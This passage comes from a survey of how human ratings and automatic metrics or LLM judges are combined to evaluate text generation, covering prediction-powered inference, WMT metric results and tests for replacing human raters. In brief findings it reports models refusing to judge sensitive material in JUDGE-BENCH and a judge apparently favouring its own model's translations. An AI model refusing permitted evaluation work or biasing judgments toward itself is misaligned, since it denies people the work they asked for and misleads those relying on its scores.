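Selection can also be unfair to the systems whose outputs are used to choose the items. Suppose two systems each fail on a tenth of all inputs, and their failures are unrelated. If the organisers run only the first system and keep the inputs on which it fails, it will fail on all of them, while the second will fail on about a tenth. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan advise against the metric average for this reason, especially with an artificial crowd. They add that a difficulty predictor trained on ratings of earlier systems can have the same bias, since new systems of the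 same type may share the earlier systems' weaknesses. WMT's 2025 difficulty predictor was trained to predict translation quality, so it may have this bias too.

The last risk is that raters may never see a kind of mistake that the metric doesn't detect, because the selector won't favor the inputs where it occurs. A random sample would include some of those inputs. Metrics do misjudge whole systems. In 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in WMT's automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human raters then placed it considerably below the best systems.

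## Combining a few human scores with many automatic ones, 2018 to 2026

A metric can help a team choose which outputs people should rate, and it can also supply scores for the rest. The team scores every output automatically, has people rate a random sample, and uses the sample to see how far off the metric is. If the metric averages 80 on the sample and people average 65, the metric is probably about 15 points too high on the unrated outputs too, so the team can subtract 15 from its average for them. This estimates the average score people would have given, often more precisely than the ratings alone. The gain in precision depends on how well the metric predicts people's scores for individual outputs, and it has mostly been small.

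### A first attempt that saved about a tenth

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, took the idea from statistical simulation, where it is called *control variates*. A control variate is a measure that rises and falls with the quantity being estimated and whose true average the researcher already knows. A metric can serve as one because a team can run it on the whole test set at almost no cost. If the rated sample has a higher average metric score than the whole set, the sample probably contains too many good outputs, and the team should lower the human average a little.

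The researchers collected about 10,000 crowd judgments of summaries from CNN/Daily Mail and of answers to questions from MS MARCO, a dataset that pairs questions with web passages. They then simulated smaller evaluations with and without the automatic metric. Using the metric reduced the number of judgments needed by only 7 to 13 per cent. They also proved that no other unbiased method could guarantee a larger reduction with the same metric and raters.

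Their formula shows what limits the saving. Let ρ be the metric's correlation with people's average opinion of single outputs, and γ the rater variance divided by the item variance. One judgment used together with the metric is then worth this many judgments used alone:

gain = (1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

With a correlation of 0.5 and equal variances, the gain is 2/1.75 ≈ 1.14, which means 12.5 per cent fewer human scores are needed. For one question-answering system, the correlation between ROUGE-L and human judgments was only 0.31. ROUGE-L rarely gave wrong answers high scores, but of 1,455 different answers, it gave less than 0.5 to 815 that people judged correct.

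Disagreement among raters also limited the gain. It would have been between 2.38 and 7.25 with a metric that matched average human opinion perfectly, and between 1.42 and 1.69 with the existing metrics and raters who never disagreed. Chaganty and colleagues reduced this disagreement by asking workers to correct a summary instead of rating it, and measuring how much they changed, which lowered γ from 1.00 to 0.36. But an edit cost about $0.40 and a rating $0.15. Relative to the spread between items, 68 edits are as precise as 100 ratings, but they would cost $27 instead of $15. The amount of editing also measures quality differently from an overall mark.

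### Prediction-powered inference step by step

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general version for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many machine predictions, for instance in astronomy or the study of proteins. For a simple average, their method is the same as the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians had long used. Applied to an evaluation, it takes the metric's average on the unrated outputs and subtracts the metric's average error on the rated ones:

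estimate = average metric score (unrated) − average of (metric − human) (rated)

Suppose a system has written 1,000 headlines. An LLM judge scores all of them from 0 to 100, and people rate four chosen at random.

| Headline | Human score | Judge's score | Judge minus human | Human minus half the judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 60 | 90 | 30 | 15 |
| 3 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 35 |
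| 4 | 80 | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| Average | 65 | 80 | 15 | 25 |

On the other 996 headlines, the judge's scores average 72. The estimate of the system's average is 65 from the human ratings alone and about 72 from the judge's scores alone. The combined estimate is 72 − 15 = 57. It is below 72 because the judge scores too high, and below 65 because the four rated headlines seem to be better than the rest.

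In this example the combined estimate is no more precise than the human ratings alone. Its precision depends mainly on how much the judge's error varies from one headline to the next, and the errors in the fourth column vary exactly as much as the human scores in the second (both have a variance of about 167). A worse judge would make the estimate less precise than if the team had ignored it. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this with a tuning weight λ, which sets how far to trust the metric:

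estimate = human average (rated) + λ · (metric average (unrated) − metric average (rated))

With λ = 0 this is the plain human average, and with λ = 1 it is the original method. For *n* rated and *N* unrated outputs, the best weight is

λ = covariance of human and metric scores / ((1 + n/N) · variance of metric scores)

For the headlines, the covariance is about 167 and the judge's variance is about 333, so λ is almost exactly 0.5. The estimate becomes 65 + 0.5 · (72 − 80) = 61. The values in the last column of the table have a variance of about 83, half that of the human scores, so the team would need only half as many ratings for the same precision. Four ratings are far too few to estimate λ reliably.

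The formula also shows why the estimate isn't systematically too high or too low, however bad the metric is. The rated outputs are chosen at random, so over many draws the metric's averages on the rated and unrated outputs are equal, and the term in brackets averages zero. A metric that gives every headline 90 leaves the human average unchanged, and one that tends to score bad headlines higher than good ones gets a negative weight and can still be useful. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) restricts λ to values between 0 and 1, but a wider range makes sense when a metric favors bad headlines or scores from 0 to 1 while people score from 0 to 100. Estimating λ from the same ratings introduces a slight bias, which quickly becomes negligible as the number of ratings grows.

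Without tuning, and with a very large number of unrated outputs, the method beats human scores alone only if

correlation > standard deviation of the metric / (2 · standard deviation of human scores)

If the two sets of scores are equally spread out, the correlation must exceed 0.5, which many metrics do not reach on single outputs. With the best λ, any correlation other than zero helps. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the tuned estimate is

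estimate ± 1.96 · √( variance of (human − λ · metric) / n + λ² · variance of metric / N )

The guarantee holds only if people rate a random sample of the outputs and the metric wasn't trained on those ratings. A metric trained on them would look more accurate on the rated outputs than it is on the rest. The selectors in the previous section violate the first condition. If a team rates outputs only for the inputs on which systems differ most, it learns the metric's error on those inputs, which may be quite different from its error on easy ones.

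The method corrects the metric's bias, but not any bias that the raters share.

### Intervals that miss the truth

Most evaluations compare systems, so Gao, Sicilia and Shi adapted the method to comparisons in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026). They replaced each human score with the difference between two systems' human scores on the same input, and did the same with the metric scores. They tested the method on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024, each with 1,098 to 1,955 inputs and 11 to 17 systems. People had rated every translation, so they could treat the full data as the truth. They repeatedly revealed 20 to 200 ratings, hid the ratings of another 800 inputs, and checked how often each method's 95 per cent interval contained the true difference between two systems.

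Intervals based only on scores from GEMBA, which prompts a large language model to judge translations, contained the true difference about 30 per cent of the time. They were very narrow because they used so many scores, but they were often centred on the wrong value. The combined method's intervals contained the true difference close to 95 per cent of the time and were consistently narrower than those from human scores alone.

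MetricX, a better metric, has the same problem to a lesser degree. A test using only MetricX scores on 880 inputs detected some real differences between systems less often than a test using human scores on 80 inputs. An unbiased metric with that much more data should have detected them more often.

### How many ratings a metric saves

The combined method narrowed the intervals much more with MetricX than with BLEU. Gao and colleagues measure this advantage with a *saving ratio*, the share of human ratings that a metric makes unnecessary. For two systems A and B, with a large supply of unrated inputs, it is

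saving ratio = (correlation of (human A − human B) with (metric A − metric B))²

The correlation is Pearson's, calculated across inputs, and a metric's overall ratio is the average over all pairs of systems. A correlation of 0.6 gives a ratio of 0.36, so 128 rated inputs with the metric give as precise an estimate as 200 without it.

No metric came near 0.36 on the datasets below. The last column shows how many rated inputs would replace 200 with the best metric.

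| Dataset | Best metric | Saving ratio | Ratings needed instead of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX | 0.155 | 169 |
| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 0.135 | 173 |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 0.093 | 181 |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 0.186 | 163 |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 0.101 | 180 |

All of these metrics are neural networks trained on earlier human ratings. On the three datasets from 2022, BLEU's ratio was between 0.005 and 0.014, so using it would save at most three ratings in 200.

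A metric can rank systems well but save very little human scoring. On English–Russian, chrF and COMET-22 had system-level correlations with human scores of 0.87 and 0.91, but their saving ratios were 0.02 and 0.10. The saving depends on how well a metric predicts human scores for individual sentences, so the saving ratio is closer to an item-level measure.

Differences between systems' scores are also harder to predict than the scores themselves. On Chinese–English, the metrics' average correlation was 0.34 with the human scores of a system's translations and 0.17 with the differences between two systems. This is probably because part of the metrics' correlation comes from recognising hard sentences, which every system translates badly. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) tested a "metric" that reads only the source sentence. Over all English–German translations from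 WMT's 2024 data, its scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the human scores, compared with 0.15 for BLEU. Its correlation with differences between systems was zero, because it gives every translation of a sentence the same score.

DiIanni and Deutsch therefore propose measuring metrics by a correlation of differences, but they pool the differences from all pairs of systems, and squaring the pooled correlation can greatly exaggerate the saving. On English–Chinese, CometKiwi's pooled correlation was 0.60, which would suggest a saving of 36 per cent, but its saving ratio was 0.186. The pooled correlation is higher if a metric's scores reflect that some systems are much worse than others on average. In a comparison of two systems, the human ratings have to establish that average gap, and a metric reduces the number of ratings needed only by predicting how the gap varies from sentence to sentence.

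Gao and colleagues checked that the ratio corresponds to real savings. For each pair of systems, they calculated how many rated inputs a test needed to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with and without each metric. The total number of ratings a metric saved correlated with its saving ratio at between 0.86 and 0.99, depending on the dataset. The ratio also distinguishes metrics more sharply than soft pairwise accuracy does. On English–German, 412 of 465 pairs of metrics differed significantly in saving ratio, compared with 306 in soft pairwise accuracy.

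Having people rate both systems on the same inputs can save more ratings than using the metric does. On English–Russian, rating the systems on different inputs increased the variance of the human-only comparison by 181 per cent on average, so a team would need almost three times as many ratings for the same precision. On English–Chinese, the increase was only 16 per cent, and the best metric saved a little more than using the same inputs did.

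### Unrated inputs and small samples

The saving ratio assumes that unrated inputs vastly outnumber rated ones. With *n* rated and *N* unrated inputs, the actual saving is

saving = N / (n + N) · saving ratio

With a ratio of 0.36, a team that wants the precision of 200 human-only ratings needs 128 human ratings if it has unlimited unrated inputs, about 139 if it has 800 unrated inputs, and 160 if it has 200. If people rate every input, the metric adds no precision. A team with a small test set would have to find more inputs of the same kind and run every system on them. A metric such as CometKiwi, which compares the translation with the source, doesn't need references for these inputs.

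WMT's 2025 evaluation left half of the segments unrated, but the organisers did not choose the rated half at random. To use the method, they would have to make the selection partly random.

A small number of ratings can also make the results look more certain than they are. Gao and colleagues simulated two equally good systems, with 20 rated and 800 unrated inputs. A test at the usual 5 per cent level should give a false positive in 5 per cent of trials. The standard test for the combined method did so in up to 12.3 per cent. With only human scores, the highest error rate at any sample size was 5.9 per cent. The combined method also has to estimate how much the metric varies and how closely it correlates with human scores, and 20 ratings are too few to do this well.

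A permutation test like the one in the previous section stayed between 4.8 and 5.1 per cent. This version first subtracts the metric's average difference, since a biased metric may favour one of two equally good systems, and then recalculates λ and the estimate after each round of random reversals. The test assumes the differences are symmetric around their average. It detects real differences somewhat less often than the standard test, especially with few ratings.

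Teams that want separate scores for each language, topic or group of users often have very few human ratings. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) examines how to choose an estimation method then. Checking the candidate methods against the same small set of ratings can understate the error of the plain human average and overstate the error of a method that uses no human ratings, so a team could wrongly reject the automatic scores.

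### A ceiling when the judge is no better than the model

Better judges should raise the saving, but developers most need evaluations of new models, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that in this case the judge can at most double the value of the human scores. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

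- Each output has a true score of 1 or 0, such as right or wrong, safe or unsafe, or better or worse than a rival's answer.
- The judge's score is also 1 or 0.
- The evaluator has both scores for a random sample of items and only the judge's scores for any number of others.
- The evaluator uses an unbiased method that considers only the scores and not what the items contain.
- The judge agrees with the true score on at least half of the outputs, but on no larger a share than the share of the model's outputs that are truly good.

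The squared correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores, ρ², then cannot exceed 0.5. The tuned method described above is the best unbiased one, and it multiplies the value of the true scores by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), so the limit is two, even with millions more judge scores. On yes-or-no questions, agreement is the same as the judge's own accuracy, so the last condition means the judge would do no better than the model it judges.

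Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge assesses 90 of the 100 answers correctly. The judge then makes as many mistakes as the model, and the effect of the judge's mistakes depends on which answers it misjudges.

| The judge's ten mistakes | Model's score according to the judge | Squared correlation | Value of 100 human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all ten wrong answers | 100% | 0 | 100 |
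| Accepts five wrong answers, rejects five right ones | 90% | 0.20 | 125 |
| Rejects ten right answers | 80% | 0.44 | 180 |

Even in the best case, only half of the 20 answers that the judge rejects are wrong. As a model improves, it fails less often, so the judge's mistakes can more easily outnumber the model's failures. The table also shows that 90 per cent agreement is a poor guide to the saving and to whether the judge's average is right.

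For judges that give graded scores or probabilities, Dorner and colleagues proved the same limit only for the tuned estimator. The proof requires a similar condition on the judge's accuracy after recalibration. If the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model, the limit rises in proportion. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could at most give a set of human scores the precision of a set four times as large.

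They also calculated the best possible gain on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers. When judges gave yes-or-no verdicts, the gain stayed below two, often well below, except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead, the gain rose slightly above two for a model about 5 per cent less accurate than the judge, but not for models of similar or greater ability.

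The main theorem doesn't cover WMT's ratings because they are graded, but the same formula converts a saving ratio into a gain. CometKiwi has the highest saving ratio in the table of translation metrics, 0.186, which makes 100 ratings worth about 123. Translation metrics could therefore improve a great deal before a twofold ceiling on the gain would matter.

The theorem does not rule out larger reductions in human scoring when judging is much easier than doing the task, as when a judge only has to check a proposed answer to a puzzle. Larger reductions may also be possible when developers evaluate cheap models that are weaker than the judge. Grouping the items before sampling could help too, although Dorner and colleagues found that even in grouped samples, a judge rarely more than doubled the value of human scores.

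Another option is to use outside knowledge about the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of true and false positives into the estimate. An evaluator who already knows that a judge wrongly rejects between 2 and 4 per cent of good answers has information that isn't assumed in the theorem, and might need less than half as many human scores. But if a new model's answers raise that rate to 10 per cent, the estimate will be biased again, and the evaluator will need new human scores to detect the bias.

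## AI judges and the renewed shortage of human scores, 2023 to 2026

Combining automatic scores with human ratings reduces the raters' work, and since 2023 many researchers have tried to eliminate that work by having an LLM judge score the outputs alone. A judge can score outputs without references or human ratings, so researchers can use it on tasks that have neither. But to check whether a judge agrees with people, they must compare its scores with human scores of similar outputs, and those human scores are still scarce.

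### How a judge produces a score

For the bridge story, an LLM judge's prompt might contain the article, one system's headline, and a request to rate the headline's accuracy from 1 to 5 and reply with only a number. A program sends the same request for each headline and records the replies. Other prompts show two outputs and ask which is better, or list criteria for the judge to check one at a time. To evaluate poems or legal advice instead of headlines, researchers only need to change the instruction.

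Judges can also avoid the main fault of BLEU and ROUGE. A judge given the article can detect that "Cracked bridge will reopen to traffic" contradicts it, and need not mark down a correct headline because its wording differs from an editor's.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the early case for AI judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 two-part questions, called MT-Bench, and had experts choose between chatbots' answers. When ties were excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85 per cent of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 81 per cent. Excluding ties, which are the closest cases, makes both figures look high. GPT-4 also gave the same verdict only 65 per cent of the time when the order of the two answers was swapped. The models are long out of date, but many researchers still argue for a judge by showing that it agrees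 with people as well as people agree with each other.

### How often researchers check their judges

Yang and colleagues found LLM judges in less than 1 per cent of papers on text generation before 2023 and in 46 per cent in 2025, against 43 per cent with human evaluation. Only 16 per cent of that year's papers compared the judge with people. Their abstract gives a much lower figure for such comparisons, "fewer than 8%", because it counts papers from all six years, including those from before judges were in use. Over the whole period, 254 papers made the comparison, and its share depends on which papers one counts:

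| Papers from 2020 to 2025 | Number | Share that compared a judge with people |
|---|---|---|
| All papers on text generation | 3,334 | 7.6% |
| Papers that used a judge | 679 | 37.4% |
| Papers that used both a judge and human evaluation | 433 | 58.7% |

The middle row best describes researchers' habits and also fits the 2025 figures, since 16 per cent is about a third of 46 per cent. Language models read the papers and produced these counts. On a sample of 90 papers, people agreed with the model 88.9 per cent of the time about whether a paper contained a comparison, so the shares could be off by several points.

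Of the 179 papers that used both AI judges and human evaluation without comparing them, 76 per cent had measured at least one quality both ways, so they already had the data for a comparison. Judges don't seem to be replacing human evaluation within individual papers. After allowing for task, year and conference, papers with a judge were 1.28 times as likely as others to include human evaluation.

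Yang's team manually collected results from 70 papers that compared AI judges with people. The judges' scores had moderately high correlations with human ratings of overall quality, but the median correlation for fluency and coherence was about 0.4 or lower. Checking a judge on overall quality therefore doesn't show that its fluency scores are sound.

*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), a study of translations adapted to their audience, found that its judge agreed well with native speakers' ratings in five languages. The correlation was above 0.86 for French and Indonesian and at least 0.73 for Khmer, Javanese and Ukrainian. The study notes that human raters using the same protocol, ESA, typically reach only 0.48 with each other. But that figure comes from other texts and other raters, and correlations are higher when the translations vary more in quality.

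### A test for replacing raters

An AI judge's correlation of 0.6 with human scores may be excellent if people hardly agree on the task, but poor if they nearly always do. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a yes-or-no test of whether the judge represents a group of human raters as well as a member of the group does. The test requires at least three people to rate the same 50 to 100 items.

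Suppose three readers give a headline 5, 3 and 4, and the judge gives it 4. The researcher leaves out each reader in turn and checks whether that reader's score or the judge's is closer to the other two readers' scores. The judge is closer than the readers who gave 5 and 3, and it ties with the reader who gave 4. A tie counts as a success for both.

The researcher repeats this for every headline. Say the judge is closer than the first reader on 25 headlines out of 100, the reader is closer on 30, and they tie on 45. The judge then does at least as well on 70 per cent and the reader on 75 per cent. The judge beats this reader if a statistical test supports

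judge's share > reader's share − ε

The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the judge is than a human rater. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. Here the reader leads by 0.05. With 100 headlines, that lead is significantly smaller than 0.2 but not significantly smaller than 0.1, so with the same scores, the judge would beat the reader if the reader were an expert but not if the reader were a crowd worker. The judge passes the whole test if it beats at least half of the raters, after a correction for testing several of them at once.

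They applied the test to six models from 2024 on ten datasets. Two of the datasets contain images, which only four of the models could process. These are the results with a plain instruction and no examples in the prompt:

| Dataset | What people judged | Raters | ε | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAX | How two associated words are related | 8 crowd workers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| LGBTeen | Emotional support in models' answers to queer youth | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
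| MT-Bench | Which of two chatbot conversations is better | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Framing | Yes-or-no questions about climate articles | 4 trained annotators | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | Opinions on four aspects of restaurants | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| SummEval | Four qualities of summaries | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| 10K Prompts | Quality of prompts | 13 trained annotators | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
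| CEBaB-S | Star rating implied by a restaurant review | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Lesion | Features of skin lesions in photographs | 6 trained annotators | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram | Descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |

Calderon and colleagues conclude that models can sometimes replace annotators, and the table supports this. The results are less encouraging for evaluating text generators. In LGBTeen, MT-Bench and SummEval, where people rated systems' answers or summaries, models passed in only two of 18 attempts, compared with 23 of 38 in the other seven datasets. Experts did the rating in the first three datasets, so the difference could be due to the raters rather than the kind of task.

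Better prompts helped on SummEval, where GPT-4o-mini, given four rated examples, beat an average of 77 per cent of the raters in repeated samples of 100 items. No prompt enabled a judge to pass on MT-Bench. GPT-4o did best there with step-by-step reasoning, but it beat only 40 per cent of the raters. Each MT-Bench rater scored about 82 items, compared with about 640 for LGBTeen, so a judge needs a clearer advantage to pass on MT-Bench.

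A dataset-wide result can also hide large differences between questions. On skin lesions, every model passed for colour features, such as the number of colours, but struggled with shape. On LGBTeen, every model passed for sensitivity, but for four of the ten qualities, none did.

SummEval also shows a weakness of the test. Mistral 7B, the weakest judge by correlation (0.12), was at least as close to the group as the omitted expert on 62 per cent of items, while GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.54, was as close on only 48 per cent. Calderon and colleagues say this is partly because some scores are much more common than others. If experts give most summaries a 5 for fluency, a judge that almost always answers 5 will be close to them without distinguishing good summaries from bad ones. Researchers should therefore look at the correlation as well as the test result.

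### The same test with changing raters

On many crowdsourcing sites, each item gets ratings from different people, so no rater has enough items for a comparison with the judge. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, describe a version that doesn't need to know who gave which rating. The researcher draws a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and takes three human ratings of each. In a copy of this sample, the judge's score replaces one of the three. The researcher computes Krippendorff's alpha for both versions and repeats the draw many times. The judge passes if, in at least 95 per cent of draws,

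alpha with the judge > human alpha − 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

If the human alpha is 0.60, the alpha with the judge must stay above 0.56. The margin grows when people disagree more, so the same rule can serve factual and subjective tasks. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when the human alpha is below 0.2, because there is then too little agreement among the raters for a judge to preserve. A judge can also pass while disagreeing with a legitimate minority view, so they suggest testing each group of raters separately when that matters.

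A November 2026 study tested 18 judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35 per cent), or 95 (47 per cent) when each judge used the best of five prompting methods for it. The higher figure somewhat overstates the judges' performance, since five attempts give a judge more chances to pass by luck. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task. The study is recent enough to show that newer models still need to be checked.

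About 100 items were often enough to check a judge, which means 300 ratings at three per item. At the $0.15 to $0.20 that Bhandari's team paid for each rating of a news summary, that would cost $45 to $60, so cost is a poor reason to skip the check on simple tasks. The result applies only to the kind of output that people rated. If the next generation of systems writes fluent text with rare, subtle errors, a judge that passed on clumsier text needs to be tested again with new human scores.

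### Large differences between tasks

The best evidence for caution comes from a broader comparison by Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* They assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with over 70,000 items that people had judged, and gave 11 models from 2023 and 2024 the raters' original instructions where these were available. The table shows rank correlations with human scores for GPT-4o, the best model on average. For comparison, the last column shows how well a single human rater agrees with the group.

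| What people rated | GPT-4o | Single rater |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in solving school maths problems | 0.82 | – |
| Recipes | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| English–German translations, 2020 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| News summaries (Newsroom) | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Conversations on set topics | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Conversations in which speakers play a character | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| English–German translations, 2023 | 0.22 | – |

GPT-4o matched or beat a single rater on recipes and came close on news summaries. A person did much better than GPT-4o on conversations, so the difficulty of the task can't fully explain the model's low scores. The best judge also varied by task. On SummEval, the open model Mixtral 8x22B scored 0.54 and GPT-4o scored 0.35. Researchers who choose a judge by its general reputation may therefore choose the wrong one for their task.

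For yes-or-no judgments, Bavaresco and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which can be read like Krippendorff's alpha. GPT-4o scored 0.84 when choosing which of two answers followed an instruction, but 0.58 on a version with deliberately misleading answers. On the safety of chatbot conversations, it scored −0.24, meaning it agreed with people less often than chance would predict. Some models refused to judge sensitive material or gave explanations instead of verdicts. The researchers replaced these replies with random ones, which lowered those models' scores.

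Every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts, and more closely with human scores of human-written text than of machine-generated text. Both findings weaken the case for replacing experts with AI judges when evaluating systems. But the comparisons are between different datasets, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gaps. Asking the models to reason first, or giving them examples, did not reliably improve agreement.

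### Whole systems and single translations at WMT

Translation has enough human scores for a stricter test. In WMT's 2025 evaluation, Lavie and colleagues compared 48 metrics and judges with human ratings. The table covers the 14 language pairs that had reference translations. The system-level figure is soft pairwise accuracy, and the item-level figure is how often the metric agrees with people on which of two translations of a segment is better, or on whether they are equally good.

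| Metric or judge | What it does | System level | Item level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Judges without a reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Judges with a reference, reasoning first | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | Judges without a reference | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Compares word meanings with the reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Compares sequences of characters with the reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
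| BERTScore | Compares word meanings with the reference | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| MetricX-25 | Predicts scores after training on human ratings | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| Sentinel-cand | Reads only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel-src | Reads only the source text | 0.509 | 0.193 |

LLM judges were best at comparing systems, while three older metrics that use references were best at comparing individual translations. On individual translations, GPT-4.1 did slightly worse than Sentinel-cand, a metric that can't tell whether a translation is correct because it isn't given the source text. The organisers include such metrics to reveal when a test rewards the wrong thing.

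Ties probably explain much of this. Sentinel-src gives every translation of a segment the same score, so it is right only when people scored two translations equally, which happened for about 19 per cent of pairs. A program that ordered translations at random and never gave ties would be right on half of the other 81 per cent, or about 40 per cent of all pairs. Claude 4 scored 35 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick 18, so both probably gave many pairs the same score. Ties matter less at the system level, where each system's score combines many segments.

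The organisers looked for other causes. Replacing soft pairwise accuracy with plain pairwise accuracy hardly changed the system-level results. Leaving out translation systems whose developers had probably tuned them for metrics raised the score of COMET-22, another metric trained on human ratings, from 0.709 to 0.770, while GPT-4.1's score barely changed. Tuning therefore explains part of the trained metrics' poor result at the system level. The test also had longer and harder texts than in earlier years, fewer segments per language pair and a wider range of languages. Lavie and colleagues call the strength of the old metrics surprising and say it needs more analysis. The raters had also scored only segments that the organisers selected with chrF, one of the winning metrics.

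The older metrics did well only where the human references were good. In language pairs where raters ranked the human reference well below the best systems, the system-level agreement of chrF and YiSi-1 was about 0.15 lower than in pairs where the reference ranked first. Several judges that did not use references did better in the pairs with poor references.

No metric or AI judge was a safe substitute for a person when translations went badly wrong, as when systems wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, or standard Arabic instead of Egyptian. The organisers measured how well each metric or judge identified translations that a rater had scored below 10 out of 100. Missed bad translations and false alarms both lowered the result. For Serbian, a second human rater reached 86 per cent, GPT-4.1 74 and chrF 17. For Bhojpuri, the second rater reached 78, Claude 4 61 and GPT-4.1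 39. For Icelandic, however, GPT-4.1 beat the second rater by 54 to 46.

### A better result in 2026

A year later, LLM judges led on single translations too. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reproduces the organisers' results for eight language pairs. On single translations, a judge based on Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.736 and chrF scored 0.601. At the system level, the judge scored 0.924 and chrF 0.890. Results still depended on the model behind the judge, and one based on the older Llama 3.3 70B scored only 0.510 on single translations, well below chrF.

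Better models are probably part of the reason, but WMT had also changed its item-level measure to the correlation of differences that DiIanni and Deutsch proposed. This measure uses the size of each difference, so a judge is penalised little for giving two nearly equal translations the same score. It also gives credit for recognising which systems are much worse on average, which LLM judges already did well in 2025.

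The references had also changed. According to WMT (2026), professionals translated the 2025 references from scratch, while the 2026 references came from editing machine translations or from automatic generation and selection. This could have hurt or helped chrF, depending on how closely the references followed the systems' wording. Running the 2026 judges on the public 2025 ratings, with both measures, would show how much of the improvement comes from the judges.

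WMT removed English–Korean from its 2026 metrics competition because it couldn't obtain human evaluations, and English–Japanese because it might not obtain them. Developers working on those language pairs can still use an AI judge, but the competition won't measure how well it works for them.

### Judges that score their relatives

Tencent's team also built its own judge, TransRubric, and compared it with ten professional annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English. The annotators' scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points, compared with 3.3 points across ten runs of TransRubric. The team presents the smaller spread as greater stability, but ten runs of one judge are more like one person rating a text ten times than ten people rating it, and a judge can repeat the same mistake on every run.

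TransRubric agreed with expert-revised scores on 59.9 per cent of pairs of translations. The ten annotators averaged 54.7 per cent, and three of them did better than TransRubric. The experts had started from the annotators' own scores, which should have favoured the annotators. TransRubric is therefore about as good as a capable annotator on this task, although neither it nor any annotator was far above 50 per cent.

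The team then used TransRubric to compare translation systems, averaging the scores of two models, one of which was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In its reasoning mode, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also ranked first as a translator, with 94.1, two points ahead of the next system. When OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B judged the systems with a different prompt, DeepSeek's model came fourth, behind Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro. This is consistent with a model favouring its own translations, but it could also mean that the two judges reward different qualities. Only human scores of the same translations could show which explanation is right.

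### Work that takes an expert an hour

The inexpensive check described above works for outputs that an ordinary reader can rate in a minute or two. Rating a treatment plan or an engineering report takes professional knowledge and much more time.

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) reduces this work by having doctors write criteria instead of scoring every answer. It has 5,000 health conversations, for which 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria, such as whether an answer advises emergency care. GPT-4.1 decides which criteria each answer meets. Like the content units in RoSE, the criteria can be reused for new systems because they don't depend on any particular answer. But doctors still had to mark a sample of answers to check GPT-4.1's judgments. The criteria can also miss harmful advice that no doctor anticipated.

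*GDPval* (2025), also from OpenAI, includes human scores of the outputs themselves. Professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks from their work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Others in the same occupation compared the models' results with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. An automatic grader agreed with the experts 66 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent agreement between experts. The small gap is encouraging, but measuring it still required paid expert comparisons.

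If each rating took an expert an hour, the 300 ratings for a replacement test would take 300 hours. At $100 an hour, the test would cost $30,000 instead of $45 to $60. If Bavaresco and colleagues are right about experts, the test is therefore most expensive on the tasks where AI judges are least likely to match human raters.

### Predicting human preferences from benchmark scores

Developers could avoid both raters and judges if ordinary benchmarks, such as exams with known answers, predicted what people prefer. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) offers the best evidence that they do. The researchers had 2,104 people compare answers from four of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, with those of GPT-3.5. At least three people judged each comparison, across 11,291 single questions and 2,081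 longer conversations. The researchers then correlated the average human ratings with the models' scores on 160 benchmarks.

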